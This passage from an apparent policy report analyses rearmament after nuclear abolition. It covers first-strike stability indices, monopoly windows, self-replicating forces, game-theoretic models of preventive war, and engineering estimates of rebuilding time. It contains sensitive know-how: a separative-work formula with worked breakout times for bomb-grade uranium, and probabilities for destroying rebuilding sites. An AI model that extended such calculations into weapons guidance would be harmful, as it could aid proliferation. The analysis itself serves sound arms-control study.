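Other things could still deter such a country. A conventional attack on its plants, sanctions or the loss of an ally might be worse for it than doing without the bomb, and a security guarantee might remove its reason for wanting one. But these measures belong to ordinary politics, and preventing rearmament would depend mostly on them. *Rethinking a Political Approach to Nuclear Abolition*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida (2025), argues more broadly that preventing nuclear war requires nations to focus more on politics than on the number and quality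 of weapons, and that many people in the nuclear debate do the reverse. On that view, a virtual arsenal would be most useful between countries that had already settled their worst disputes and therefore needed it least.

### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement between the two sides is about values, such as how much inequality among states is tolerable. The rest is about at least seven factual premises.

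- Critics assume that the first few weapons could cripple a rival's rebuilding or force it to surrender. Bollfrass doubts that such a small force could decide a war.
- Drell and Jeanloz believe that a buried and scattered rebuilding system could survive an attack. Ford doubts that enough of it would still work together afterwards.
- Schell's argument requires rivals to finish close together. His critics expect differences in industry, politics and secrecy to leave one side alone with the bomb for long enough to use it.
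- Schelling thinks that almost any capable government could hide the material for a bomb, while Bollfrass would limit this to the United States and Russia.
- Sagan expects governments in a disarmed world to respond more firmly to a violation than they do now. Kay expects them to look for reasons not to respond.
- Proponents generally assume that states want nuclear weapons to deter other nuclear weapons. To the extent that states have other motives, the threat of matching rearmament loses its force.
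- Schelling regards the present nuclear balance as quiet and fairly safe. Supporters of abolition think that it will eventually fail, or that many more countries will join it, and so they are willing to accept a riskier alternative than he is.

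## Calculating how rebuilding speed affects stability

The danger of a rearmament race depends partly on quantities such as how long one side has the bomb before the other, and how many weapons it has built by the end of that time. Schelling suggested a way to describe these quantities in a 1976 article, which asked whether India "had" the bomb after exploding a nuclear device a couple of years earlier. He compared this to asking whether Switzerland has an army, and answered "not really, but it could have one tomorrow if it decided today". He argued that one needs to know a government's schedule of how many weapons it could have ready, of what yield and by what date. The United States took about five years to build its first two weapons. Schelling guessed that India, having since built an arsenal, might need only a few weeks to rebuild it after disarming, or less if it kept its people and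 supplies ready.

Analyzing a rearmament race means comparing the two sides' rebuilding schedules. Each schedule has a lead time before the first weapon is finished, then a rate at which finished weapons arrive. "Rebuilding speed" can refer to either, but shortening the lead time affects stability quite differently from raising the rate.

### What a first-strike index compares

Cold War analysts studied forces that already existed rather than schedules for building them. Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general who worked at RAND, developed the most prominent method for measuring the temptation to strike first. He and David Thaler set it out in RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (1989), and Kent explained the reasoning in a memoir RAND published in 2008. The usual test of deterrence compared the consequences of attacking with those of leaving things as they were. Kent thought that leaders in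 a crisis would instead compare striking first with absorbing the enemy's first strike.

Kent assumed that the attacker would spend some of its weapons on the victim's forces, starting with the easiest targets, such as submarines in port and bombers on the ground. He counted the weapons the victim had left and those the attacker had not yet used. He then converted both numbers into damage to what each country valued, including its people, industry and leaders, using a curve that flattens as the best targets run out. He scored how badly each side fared by adding the share of its own value that it lost to 0.3 times the share of the enemy's value that it failed to destroy. He chose a weight below one because he expected governments to care more about limiting damage to themselves than about inflicting it.

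If whichever side strikes first destroys 80% of what the other values and loses 20% of its own, striking first costs 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.26, and striking second costs 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 1.04. Kent divided the cost of striking first by the cost of striking second for each country, then multiplied the two ratios. Here each ratio is 0.25, so the index is about 0.06. The index runs from 0, which means complete instability, to 1, which means that neither side can reduce its costs by striking first.

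Neither Kent's formula nor the related model in Canavan's *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces* (Los Alamos, 1997) includes weapons built after the first strike. Canavan defines the second strike as the missiles that survived the first, and gives no value to missiles left at the end of the exchange, though he notes that this last assumption would be simple to remove. *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World* extends the approach to all possible coalitions of nuclear powers, using their arsenals, vulnerable weapons, defences and value targets, but not their production. Chrzanowski warned in *Impact of a Reduced Nuclear Weapons Stockpile on Strategic Stability* (1991) that such models simulate one massive attack followed by retaliation, and can address only a narrow class of questions about stability.

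Leaving out production made sense if a single exchange between two huge arsenals would decide the war, but it makes less sense for forces that can regrow. If the victim in the example above rebuilds quickly enough to destroy 60% of the attacker's value instead of 20%, the cost of going first rises to 0.66 and the cost of going second falls to 0.92. This raises the index from 0.06 to about 0.51. This calculation, like those on races and regrowth below, uses invented numbers and is not a published result. It also favors the victim, because it ignores the possibility that the attacker might regrow too and strike again before the victim has finished rebuilding.

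The closest thing to rebuilding in Kent's work was "generating" forces, which means making existing weapons harder to destroy by sending submarines to sea or moving mobile missiles out of their bases. He found that doing this early in a crisis improved first-strike stability, although many people thought it made war more likely. Even so, he preferred forces that could survive on an ordinary day without an order. A virtual arsenal has no weapons to send to sea until its owner builds them.

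### Steady production and the monopoly window

Take the disarmed rivals A and B again. A starts to rebuild, and B follows after a detection delay of d months, which includes the time B's government takes to make up its mind. If A's lead time is L₁ and B's is L₂, A has its first weapon after L₁ months and B has its first after d + L₂. The monopoly window therefore lasts

d + L₂ − L₁ months.

This is why a shorter lead time closed B's two-month gap in the border quarrel described earlier. B benefits equally from saving a month on detection or on production.

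If the lead times are equal, they cancel out and the window is d. A treaty that made everyone rebuild more slowly would therefore lengthen the warning, which is the time between B's response and A's first weapon, but would not by itself shorten the monopoly. With lead times of three months and a delay of one month, diplomats have two months to stop the race. With lead times of a year, they would have eleven months if B still noticed after one month.

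The rate of production determines what A can do with its monopoly. If A builds r weapons a month and the lead times are equal, it has r × d weapons when its monopoly ends. Suppose the lead time is three months, the delay is one month and the rate is ten weapons a month. A has no weapons until the end of the third month and ten at the end of the fourth, when B is about to finish its first. Suppose also that B is rebuilding at eight sites, any one of which could produce weapons alone, and that each of A's weapons has a 0.8 chance of destroying the site it is aimed at.

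If A spreads its ten weapons as evenly as it can, six sites receive one weapon and two sites receive two. A site that receives two survives only if both fail, which happens 4% of the time. The chance that A destroys all eight sites is therefore 0.8⁶ × 0.96², or about 24%. A would use up its arsenal in the attack, and B would have about a 76% chance of keeping at least one working site.

The other rows of the table change the production rate, the delay or B's lead time.

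| Production on each side | Detection delay | B's lead time | A's weapons at the end of the window | Chance that A destroys all eight sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a month | 1 month | 3 months | 10 | 24% |
| 20 a month | 1 month | 3 months | 20 | 82% |
| 20 a month | Half a month | 3 months | 10 | 24% |
| 10 a month | 1 month | 5 months | 30 | 97% |

Doubling production on both sides raises A's chance from 24% to 82%, because A has twice as many weapons to use before B has any. B would have gained in the same way if it had started first. Schelling pointed out in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005, first published in 1960) that an advantage in striking first makes war more likely even when both sides have it. The two countries would have to halve the detection delay to undo the effect of doubling the production rate, so inspection has to improve as fast as production does.

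The method of dividing weapons among targets is related to Canavan's model, in which a target that receives r weapons survives with probability qʳ, where q is the chance that one weapon fails. Canavan used the average number of weapons per target, which is reasonable for thousands of warheads. Here the average is 1.25 weapons per site, and using it would give A a 32% chance instead of 24%. Each site can only receive a whole number of weapons, so with numbers this small one has to treat the sites separately.

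A could also do better by firing one weapon at a time and checking the result. It would then need eight successes in ten shots, and its chance would rise to about 68%. Chrzanowski described a similar reduction for large forces. In his example, damaging half of the targets, measured by value, took 1,500 weapons if all of them worked and more than 2,200 if only 80% did. If commanders could see which missiles had failed at launch and replace them, they would need about 300 fewer weapons. Good reconnaissance can thus increase the threat to B even if A builds no more weapons, although firing in sequence gives B time to move or hide what is left.

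### How B arranges its sites

So far, each of B's eight sites could make complete weapons on its own. If B needs all eight, perhaps because one makes plutonium cores and another makes detonators, A only has to destroy one of them. With ten weapons, A would fail about once in ten million attempts. A would not need to wait until it had ten, because its first weapon would succeed 80% of the time and three weapons aimed at one site would succeed more than 99% of the time. Halving the detection delay makes almost no difference here, although it made a great difference when the sites were independent.

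Splitting the sites into two complete production lines of four sites each would hardly help. A could aim five weapons at one site in each line and stop both lines with a probability of over 99.9%. With four lines of two sites each, A's chance would still be about 91%. B therefore gains little from adding sites if it needs all of them, and much more from adding complete lines. Once B has more lines than A has weapons, at least one line is certain to survive. If A makes ten weapons a month and the delay is one month, B would need eleven lines to be certain that one survives. If A makes twenty a month, B would need twenty-one, which might cost more than keeping a few finished weapons.

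This agrees with *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988), which found that the types of weapons in the superpowers' finished forces, and how they were based, affected first-strike stability more than the total number did. Simply cutting the number could reduce stability. Likewise, a treaty that counted B's rebuilding sites would not distinguish eight independent plants from one production process spread over eight buildings.

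The result also depends heavily on the chance that each weapon works. Canavan thought this was probably 0.6 to 0.8 for the missiles of the 1990s. At 0.6, ten weapons would destroy all eight independent sites only about 3% of the time, and twenty would do so about 38% of the time. Newly rebuilt, untested weapons might be near the bottom of that range or below it. Low reliability would protect B much less if B needed every site, because an attacker would then have to destroy only one, and three weapons aimed at the same site would destroy it 94% of the time even at 0.6.

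If A does not attack, its advantage fades. Both sides build ten weapons a month, so A stays ten ahead, but the ratio of its arsenal to B's falls. A has 20 weapons to B's 10 two months after A starts production, 60 to 50 after six months and 120 to 110 after a year. A race between two factories is therefore most dangerous near its start. The danger can last longer in a race between forces that copy themselves.

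### Forces that copy themselves

Suppose that every unit can make another unit, and that the force doubles every D days. A and B each begin with one unit, but B begins d days later. By then A's force has doubled d/D times, so A has 2^(d/D) units to B's one. Both forces then grow by the same percentage each day, so the ratio stays constant. A 30-day head start gives A a lead of 2 to 1 if the doubling time is 30 days, and about 19.5 to 1 if it is 7 days.

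The table compares this with steady production, using the same 30-day start.

| Days since A began to produce | Steady production, 10 a month | Doubling every 30 days | Doubling every 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 to 10 | 4 to 2 | 380 to 20 |
| 90 | 30 to 20 | 8 to 4 | 7,420 to 380 |
| 180 | 60 to 50 | 64 to 32 | 55 million to 2.8 million |

A shorter doubling time leaves B less time to notice that A has started copying. To keep A's lead to 2 to 1 or less, B has to start within one doubling time of A starting. An inspection system that took two weeks to raise the alarm would be good enough if forces doubled every month. If they doubled every week, the same system would allow A a lead of 4 to 1.

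B could make up for a late start by keeping a larger reserve. If forces double every 7 days, starting with about 20 units instead of one would cancel A's 30-day lead. The equivalent in a virtual arsenal is keeping factories and staff in good order. B could also copy faster. If its force doubled every 5 days and A's every 7, B would catch up 105 days after A started, when each side had about 33,000 units. That would be too late if A needed only a thousand units to win the war.

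In steady production, if both sides build faster, the ratio between their arsenals at any given date stays the same, although A has more weapons to use during its monopoly. When forces copy themselves, building faster also increases the ratio. B is then no longer sure that its position will improve if it survives the first month, and A has less reason to fear that its lead will soon disappear. This weakens one motive for A to attack at once, since Kahn's argument for striking early depended on the leader expecting its lead to be temporary. But it might make B more desperate, especially if B expected A to use its lead later.

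### Regrowth under attack

Fast copying can also help the victim of an attack. Suppose B's force grows undisturbed for 30 days, A destroys some of it, and the cycle repeats. With a 30-day doubling time, the force doubles between strikes, so it shrinks over each cycle only if A destroys more than 50% of it. With a 7-day doubling time, it grows to 19.5 times its size between strikes, and A has to destroy more than about 95% of it each time to make it shrink. In general, the force shrinks only if the fraction destroyed is more than 1 − 2^(−T/D), where T is the time between strikes and D is the doubling time.

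Suppose B has 1,000 units and A strikes every 30 days, destroying 90% of them each time. A force that doubles every 30 days falls to 100, recovers to 200, falls to 20 and soon disappears. A force that doubles every 7 days also falls to 100, but it grows to about 1,950 units by the second strike and about 3,800 by the third. A could still wear down the faster-growing force by striking less than about 23 days apart. For the slower one, strikes less than about 100 days apart would be enough.

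A protected factory gives a different result. If the factory makes ten weapons a month and each monthly strike destroys 90% of the finished weapons but misses the factory, B will have about eleven weapons just before each strike and one just after it. The force neither disappears nor outgrows the strikes. A self-copying force has no factory to maintain this minimum, because each lost unit also reduces its capacity to make more. It can outgrow the strikes if enough units survive, but it cannot rebuild once all of them are destroyed.

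These thresholds are averages, and a small force can be wiped out by chance. If 20 units each have a 10% chance of surviving, two survive on average, but about 12% of the time none do. The calculation also assumes that the units survive or fail independently. If they share a defect or depend on the same power supply, one attack could destroy them all.

A's strikes may be limited to destroying a fixed number of B's units rather than a fixed percentage. If each monthly strike can destroy up to 100 units and B's force doubles every 30 days, the force shrinks when it has fewer than 200 units before a strike and grows when it has more. If it doubles every 7 days, the threshold is about 105 units. Once B's force is above the threshold, A cannot stop its growth with strikes of the same size, so A has a strong incentive to strike early. Rapid regrowth makes a large force harder to destroy, but it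 also shortens the time A has to destroy a small one.

Regrowth helps only if it finishes before the war ends, so to include it in an index like Kent's, an analyst would first have to assume how long the war would last and how often each side could strike.

### The ceiling on growth

No force can keep doubling for long. The 55 million units in the table would need materials, energy and somewhere to operate. Nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium, and copies of a program need chips and the power to run them. Copying can fill the available capacity sooner, but it cannot increase that capacity unless the units can also make or seize more of what they need, which also takes time.

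Suppose that A and B each have enough hardware for 1,000 units, that their forces double every 7 days and that A starts 30 days early. A fills its hardware on about day 70, when B has only 51 units, a ratio of about 19.5 to 1. A then stops growing, and B catches up by about day 100. With a 30-day doubling time, A's lead is only 2 to 1, but it does not start to shrink until about day 300. Faster copying therefore gives A a much larger advantage for a much shorter time.

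If the ceilings are unequal, the country with the higher one will eventually have the larger force, whatever the doubling time and whoever started first. For example, ceilings of 3,000 and 1,000 units lead to a final ratio of 3 to 1. A limit on hardware would then affect the final balance more than a limit on copying speed, though copying speed would still determine how far ahead A was in the early weeks.

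A and B might instead compete for the same supply, such as ore on open ground or computers that either could take over. If there is enough for 1,000 units and both sides copy themselves until it runs out, a 7-day doubling time leaves A with about 951 units and B with 49. With a 30-day doubling time, the split is about 667 to 333. A limit on a shared supply can therefore make the early lead permanent, although a limit helps the latecomer catch up when each country has its own supply.

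The ceiling also gives an attacker a reason to destroy hardware rather than just erase units. If A erases 95% of B's 1,000 units but leaves the hardware intact, the survivors can fill it again in about 30 days if they double every week, or 130 days if they double every month. If A destroys half of the remaining hardware in each strike and B cannot replace it, there is room for 500 units after the first strike, 250 after the second and less than one after the tenth. Faster copying does not increase that capacity.

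Suppose B now manufactures enough new hardware for 100 units a month. If each monthly strike still destroys half the total, B will settle at about 200 units just before each strike, provided that copying is quick enough to fill the new hardware between strikes. An ordinary factory that makes 100 weapons a month, with half the stock lost each month, would give the same result. Once the force has reached its ceiling, hardware production limits its regrowth, and B again has factories to protect.

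Stored plutonium can also limit a nuclear rearmament race. If each country has enough for 40 weapons and builds ten a month, A reaches its limit of 40 after four months of production and B reaches the same number a month later. The size of the permitted stockpile would not change the monopoly window in this case, but with plutonium for only five weapons, A could not attack all eight of B's sites.

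### Decisions, hidden stocks and delivery

These calculations leave out the decision to attack. A 24% chance of disarming a rival might tempt one government and frighten another, and Schelling and his critics disagree about whether leaders would act on it. Kent distinguished first-strike stability, which depends only on the structure and posture of the forces, from crisis stability, which also depends on stress, poor information and misread intentions. He did not think he could measure crisis stability. *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (Davis, 1989), by another RAND analyst, models the people who decide whether to attack.

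Hidden weapons can greatly change the window. If A kept five bombs when it claimed to have disarmed, its monopoly starts before it has rebuilt anything and lasts for the whole d + L₂ months, or four months instead of one in the original example. If B kept five bombs and A suspects it, A can never be confident that it has a monopoly. Kent and his colleagues concluded, but chose not to emphasize, that some cheating on arms control agreements could improve first-strike stability. If each side knew that the other had extra weapons but not where they were, neither could destroy the other's. This benefit depends on both sides having hidden weapons and knowing about the other's, which is hard to achieve when each is trying to keep its own secret.

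A finished warhead is also of little use without something to carry it. Schelling expected former nuclear powers to have plans to "mobilize or commandeer delivery systems", but the delivery systems may not be ready when the warheads are. If A has ten warheads but only five missiles, at least three of B's eight sites survive. Missile defences around B's sites could also help some of them survive. For the superpowers' large arsenals, however, Kent and Thaler (1990) concluded in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* that nationwide missile defences on either side would generally erode first-strike stability.

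Nobody in a real race would know the inputs exactly, and small errors matter most when forces copy themselves. If A starts 30 days before B, a doubling time of 10 days gives A a lead of 8 to 1, while a doubling time of 5 days gives it 64 to 1. Uncertainty about the delay has a similar effect. If forces double every 7 days and B is equally likely to respond after 15 days or after 45, A's lead will be either about 4 to 1 or about 86 to 1. If B's planners prepare for the average delay of 30 days, they will expect a lead of 19.5 to 1, but half the time the actual lead will be more than four times that.

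## Game-theoretic models of arming that takes time

Whether A attacks during its monopoly depends on what it expects B to do later, and whether B starts rebuilding depends on how it expects A to respond. Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions that depend on each other in this way. Analysts look for an equilibrium, a set of plans in which neither side could do better by changing only its own plan. In several published models, one state can start to arm, its rival may notice late, and force can stop the programme. Most of these models were built to study ordinary nuclear proliferation, so their results need some adjustment for a disarmed world.

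### A promise that B cannot make

War destroys things that both sides want, so if A and B can foresee how a war would end, some peaceful division should leave both better off than fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, asks why they might still fail to reach one, even if neither has any secrets. Suppose that B is weak now but will soon be strong. B can promise A concessions in return for peace, but once it is strong it will want to take them back, and no court can enforce the promise. A foresees this and attacks while it still has the advantage.

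In Powell's version of this story, the two states divide a benefit, such as the income from a territory, in every period for ever. A makes an offer in each round, and B accepts it or fights. A can also fight instead of conceding anything. The winner of a war keeps the whole benefit, less a fraction d that the fighting destroys. B would win today with probability p, and from the next round onwards with probability p + Δ. If both governments care enough about the future, A attacks at once when

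Δ(1 − d) > d.

A fights when it would lose more by letting the shift happen than the war would destroy. If war destroys 20% of the benefit, any sudden shift of more than 25 percentage points leads to war. A shift of 40 points in one round does so because A would lose 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 of the benefit, more than the 0.2 that war destroys. Spreading the same shift over two rounds would not prevent the war if both governments care a great deal about the future, because even if B offered A the whole benefit for those two rounds, A would still lose more in all the later ones. A slow change in the balance is safer than a sudden one only if it takes long enough for B's concessions in the meantime to matter.

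Powell shows that an advantage in striking first can make bargaining break down in much the same way. If attacking raises a state's chance of winning by f and being attacked lowers it by f, bargaining breaks down when 2f(1 − d) > d. A state that negotiates gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift of power. The leader in a rearmament race could face both problems at once, because B is catching up and B's plants are most vulnerable before it has a bomb.

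Powell also explains why A might attack even if B is not growing stronger. A may be able to deter B indefinitely, but at such expense that a war to remove the threat seems cheaper. He cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of permanently deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. Kahn similarly feared that the leader in a rearmament race would attack to avoid a long balance of terror.

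### A slow programme and a fast one

Powell's shift in power arrives on schedule. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, leave its timing to chance. In the case closest to the monopoly window, A has the new weapon and B does not. B makes an offer, and A accepts it, rejects it or goes to war. If there is no war, B acquires the weapon in that period with probability λ, and the bargaining continues. Both sides know the odds, but neither knows when B will succeed. Their condition for war, slightly rearranged, is

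[δλ / (1 − δ)] × (p₁ − p₂ − c_A − c_B) > 1 − (p₁ − c_A).

Here p₁ is A's chance of winning a war while only A has the weapon, and p₂ is its chance once both sides have it. c_A and c_B are each side's costs of war, expressed as shares of the benefit, and they recur every period. The discount factor δ is the value of next period's benefits relative to this period's. The left side is what A expects to lose when B arms, adjusted for the costs of war and how soon B is likely to succeed. The right side is what A gives up now by fighting, since B could offer A the entire benefit while A's monopoly lasts.

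As an invented example, suppose each period is a month, B's bomb would cut A's chance of winning from 90% to 50%, each side's costs are 0.175 and δ is 0.99. The left side is then 4.95λ and the right side is 0.275. If B needs three years on average to build the bomb, λ is 1/36 and the left side is about 0.14, so A accepts a settlement. If B needs only six months on average, λ is 1/6 and the left side is about 0.83, three times the right side, so A attacks. The threshold is an average of 18 months.

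This complicates the case for virtual arsenals. B's ability to rebuild quickly is supposed to discourage A from breaking the treaty, but if A has already broken it, the same ability gives A a reason to attack immediately. A would have less reason to attack if B rebuilt more slowly.

Rebuilding quickly also protects B, because A has less time to act. Bas and Coe let A attack before B has another chance of finishing, and they treat giving B that chance as an artificial complication of the bargaining rules. But the complication matters when a state can rebuild in months. If A needs three months to prepare an attack, B finishes first about 8% of the time when its programme averages three years, and about 42% of the time when it averages six months. The model predicts peace once both have the weapon, so the most dangerous programme is quick enough to alarm A but slow enough for A to stop. A government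 that expects its rival to rebuild quickly also has a reason to prepare the attack before any race begins.

Bas and Coe's model can also start with neither side armed, its closest case to a world after abolition. War is then more likely if one side expects to get the weapon first, or if both expect a war once either has it. Suppose that the two sides would have equal chances in a war now, that a monopoly would raise the holder's chance to 90%, and that A's programme would take six months on average and B's three years. A's expected chance of winning would rise by almost six percentage points in the next month alone. With equal programmes, the expected change would be zero. But fear of a later war can still make war now more likely, because a side that expects to be attacked at the end of the race has less reason to keep the peace.

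Bas and Coe argue that war at this stage is less likely if states do not know what the next technology will be or who will get it. This uncertainty would protect former nuclear powers less, because they already know what the bomb does and roughly how long their rivals took to build it.

### Watching for the last stage

A real programme usually gets closer to success as it goes on. When Bas and Coe let λ rise with time, they find that A may put off a damaging war until B is nearly finished, but B can succeed earlier than A expected. They think this helps explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, since American leaders thought a Soviet bomb was further away than it was.

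In Bas and Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), A cannot directly observe the progress of B's programme, which has two stages. In each period B chooses whether to invest, and A sometimes receives a signal showing which stage the programme has reached. In the case they concentrate on, A attacks at once if it learns that B is in the second stage. If no signal arrives, A estimates the probability that B has reached the second stage and attacks if this estimate becomes high enough.

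The formula for this estimate, in Bas and Coe's appendix, has a surprising consequence for fast programmes. Let ε be the chance per period of moving from the first stage to the second, and λ the chance of finishing once there. If λ is greater than ε, the estimate never rises above

ε(1 − λ) / [λ(1 − ε)],

however long A waits. If λ is equal to or smaller than ε, the estimate approaches certainty.

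Suppose B has a 10% chance each month of entering the second stage. If that stage takes 20 months on average, then after a year with no signal and no bomb, A should put the chance that B is in it at about 63%. If the stage takes only two months on average, A's estimate levels off at about 11%, because B would probably have finished the bomb already if it had entered the stage. A must then either attack on a weak suspicion, and risk what Bas and Coe call a "mistaken" preventive war, or wait for clear evidence, and risk a surprise bomb because it has only about two months to find that evidence.

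Diplomacy has a similar timing problem. In separate work on nonproliferation deals, Bas and Coe find that agreements are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or when the rival believes the programme is close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, and a state that expects one will refuse an earlier offer and keep building. If the last stage of rebuilding took a few weeks, the two sides might have hardly any time to negotiate the late deal.

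### Whether doubt provokes or deters

In these models B always wants to arm if it can. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, let B choose whether to invest in a programme. A may or may not detect the investment, and then decides whether to attack before the programme changes the balance of power. They find that there is peace if A can see B's decision perfectly, because B knows that a large programme would bring an attack and so does not start one.

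If A might miss B's weapons programme, B may be tempted to finish a bomb in secret and then present A with it. A knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. Neither side can safely be predictable. If B never armed, A would stop attacking, and B could then arm safely. B therefore arms some of the time, and A attacks some of the time.

In simplified form, a preventive war is worthwhile for A if qS > C, where q is the probability that a programme exists and will succeed, S is the loss it would cause A, and C is A's loss from the war. If S is 0.4 and C is 0.1, A has a reason to attack once q exceeds 25%. If A attacked at that point, there would be about a 75% chance that the programme did not exist or would have failed. A disarmed state with idle plants and regular rearmament drills would find it hard to keep its rival's estimate of q low. Faster rebuilding would make this harder still,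 because inspectors would have less time to detect a secret start.

Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, view doubt more favourably. In their model, A is a big power with advanced weapons and B is a small power without them. B does not know how willing A is to go to war, and A cannot be sure whether B is an ordinary government or one that might pass weapons to terrorists. A can first send B a conciliatory or tough message, which costs nothing to send. B then decides whether to pay for a weapons programme that may fail, privately learns the result and decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. Finally, A decides whether to attack.

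Some versions of A would always attack and some never would. The important ones are "opportunists", who would attack an unarmed B but not an armed one that seems ordinary. If g is A's gain from attacking an unarmed B, c is the extra loss it would suffer if B had weapons, and h is the harm it expects from leaving an armed B alone, an opportunist is a government for which

0 < g < c − h.

Full inspection would show an opportunist when B was unarmed, so B has a strong reason to arm before the inspectors come. If B can keep A unsure whether B is armed, the doubt itself protects B, so B may not build the weapons. Both countries can then be better off without inspections. But an opportunist will sometimes attack an armed B by mistake.

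In Debs and Monteiro's model, A attacks because it fears what B will become, and doubt makes that fear worse. Doubt has the opposite effect on the opportunist in Baliga and Sjöström's model, who wants to exploit B's present weakness and becomes cautious when unsure. The leader in a rearmament race could have both motives. Ambiguity is also less likely to keep a state with a virtual arsenal from building a bomb, since the state has already paid for much of what it needs and may build one even if doubt gives it some protection.

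### Inspections that reveal targets

Mazarr's dilemma between verification and survivability is part of a more general problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) try to explain why states rarely agree to build fewer arms, even though both sides would save money that an arms race wastes. They argue that an agreement needs enough monitoring to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security.

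In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can arm secretly and the other has to decide whether monitoring would make an agreement worth keeping. In simplified form, their result is that an agreement is possible only if m ≤ s, where m is the least monitoring that would catch cheating in time and s is the most that the inspected state can safely allow. In an appendix, they let both states arm, as could happen after abolition, and find that the main results still hold.

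Faster rebuilding tends to raise m. An annual visit might be enough if a bomb took five years to build, but a lead time of two months would require almost continuous monitoring of the plants, and perhaps of the people who would work in them. Faster rebuilding would not by itself raise s, although burying the plants or building many independent production lines might. Sagan wants inspection to assure every state that no other is rearming. This is therefore easier to achieve if states can rebuild only slowly, or if they can survive having their plants found.

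### Several rivals rebuilding at once

No published game-theoretic model seems to deal specifically with rearmament after abolition. Bas and Coe's case with neither side armed comes close, but they assume that monitoring is too poor to enforce an arms control agreement and that chance, not a government's decision, determines who gets the weapon. Both assumptions leave out much of what an abolition treaty would be meant to do. In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström 2004), two players do decide whether to arm. Each would usually prefer that neither did but will arm if it expects the other to, so private doubts about the other side can start an arms race. But the players choose at the same time and arming has no lead time, so neither can see the other start and respond.

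With more than two rivals, other assumptions fail as well. In the models of Powell and of Bas and Coe, the winner of a war keeps everything and has no one left to fear. But if A used its first ten weapons against B, it might have none left to deter C. A would also have more programmes to watch. If five countries each needed three years on average and succeeded independently, the chance that at least one would finish in a given month would be about 13%, roughly the same as for a single programme that needed seven to eight months on average. To keep its monopoly, A would have to stop all five, so prevention would take more effort and be less likely to work.

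The five programmes would probably not be independent either. Allies might share designs or material, and an attack on one country could persuade the others to speed up. Concessions are also harder to arrange, because territory or money that B gives A to keep the peace may make A more dangerous to C. If several countries wanted to stop B, each might wait for another to fight the war, which would make prevention less likely than in the two-player models.

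A government may not act as a single player, even when only two governments are involved. Powell gives an example in which the faction in power chooses war because winning would improve its chance of staying in office, although a settlement would leave the country better off. Rebuilding programmes could create factions of this kind, including Müller's "arsenal-keepers", whose influence would depend on the danger of a race.

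## Engineering estimates of how long rebuilding takes

In the example based on Bas and Coe's model, A attacked if it expected B to need less than 18 months, on average, to build a bomb. The evidence on whether a real country could rebuild that fast is patchy. No country has given up a nuclear arsenal and then rebuilt it, so the public figures come from calculations, a design exercise, the repair of ageing warheads and plans for using stored ones. The times in the proposals, such as RAND's "matter of months", are goals a planner might set. Ford found almost no work on what a disarmed state would want to rebuild, or how many weapons it would need.

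A state starting from nothing has to obtain uranium or plutonium, shape it into a core, and surround the core with explosives, detonators and electronics. It then needs an aircraft or missile to carry the weapon, crews who know how to handle it and a system for giving them orders. The more thoroughly a state has disarmed, the more of this it would have to repeat. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) describes a scale from a 2011 study that ranks disarmament by the cost and difficulty of reversing it. At one end, a state has dismantled its weapons but kept the parts. At the other, it has also given up the means of production. Ritchie would extend the scale to include limits on civilian reactors and fuel plants.

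### Enough uranium for a bomb

The best-known estimates concern fissile material. Officials and journalists, for instance when discussing Iran, often use "breakout time" to mean the time a country would need to produce enough of it for one bomb, which is only part of the lead time.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and weapon designers prefer about 90%. Centrifuges raise the concentration by splitting a feed of uranium into an enriched product and a depleted waste. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. If F kilograms of feed at concentration f yield P kilograms of product at p and W kilograms of waste at w, the work required is

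P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)].

Suppose a state wants 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%, which is close to the amount international inspectors treat as enough for a bomb. Its plant has 5,000 centrifuges, each doing five units of work a year, for a total of 25,000 units. The table shows how long the plant would take from three starting points. The times are based on waste containing 0.3% uranium-235 when the feed is natural uranium, 0.71% when the feed is reactor fuel, and 4% when the feed is already enriched to 20%.

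| Starting material | Feed needed | Separative work | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 0.7% | 5,460 kg | 4,820 units | 70 days |
| Reactor fuel, 4% | 680 kg | 1,240 units | 18 days |
| Uranium at 20% | 134 kg | 250 units | 4 days |

Most of the enrichment work goes into the early stages, so a country with a stock of ordinary reactor fuel has already done about three quarters of it. A civilian plant that can supply one large power reactor, which needs roughly 100,000 units of enrichment a year, could make the material for a bomb from natural uranium in under three weeks. Real times would be somewhat longer, because operators may have to reconnect the centrifuges and will lose some uranium.

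A former nuclear power might not need to enrich uranium if a treaty let it keep the material from its old weapons. Whether it used that material or enriched more, it would still need the rest of the weapon to be ready. Newly enriched uranium also leaves the centrifuges as a gas, uranium hexafluoride, which chemists have to turn into metal before anyone can cast and machine it.

### Three physicists and a library

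In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in California began to test how hard it would be to design a nuclear bomb without access to secrets. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the records of this "Nth Country Experiment" that the US government has released. Livermore chose two young physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists could use open literature and the laboratory's computers, but had to avoid classified information. They communicated with their supervisors only in writing, so that the supervisors' facial expressions could not give them hints.

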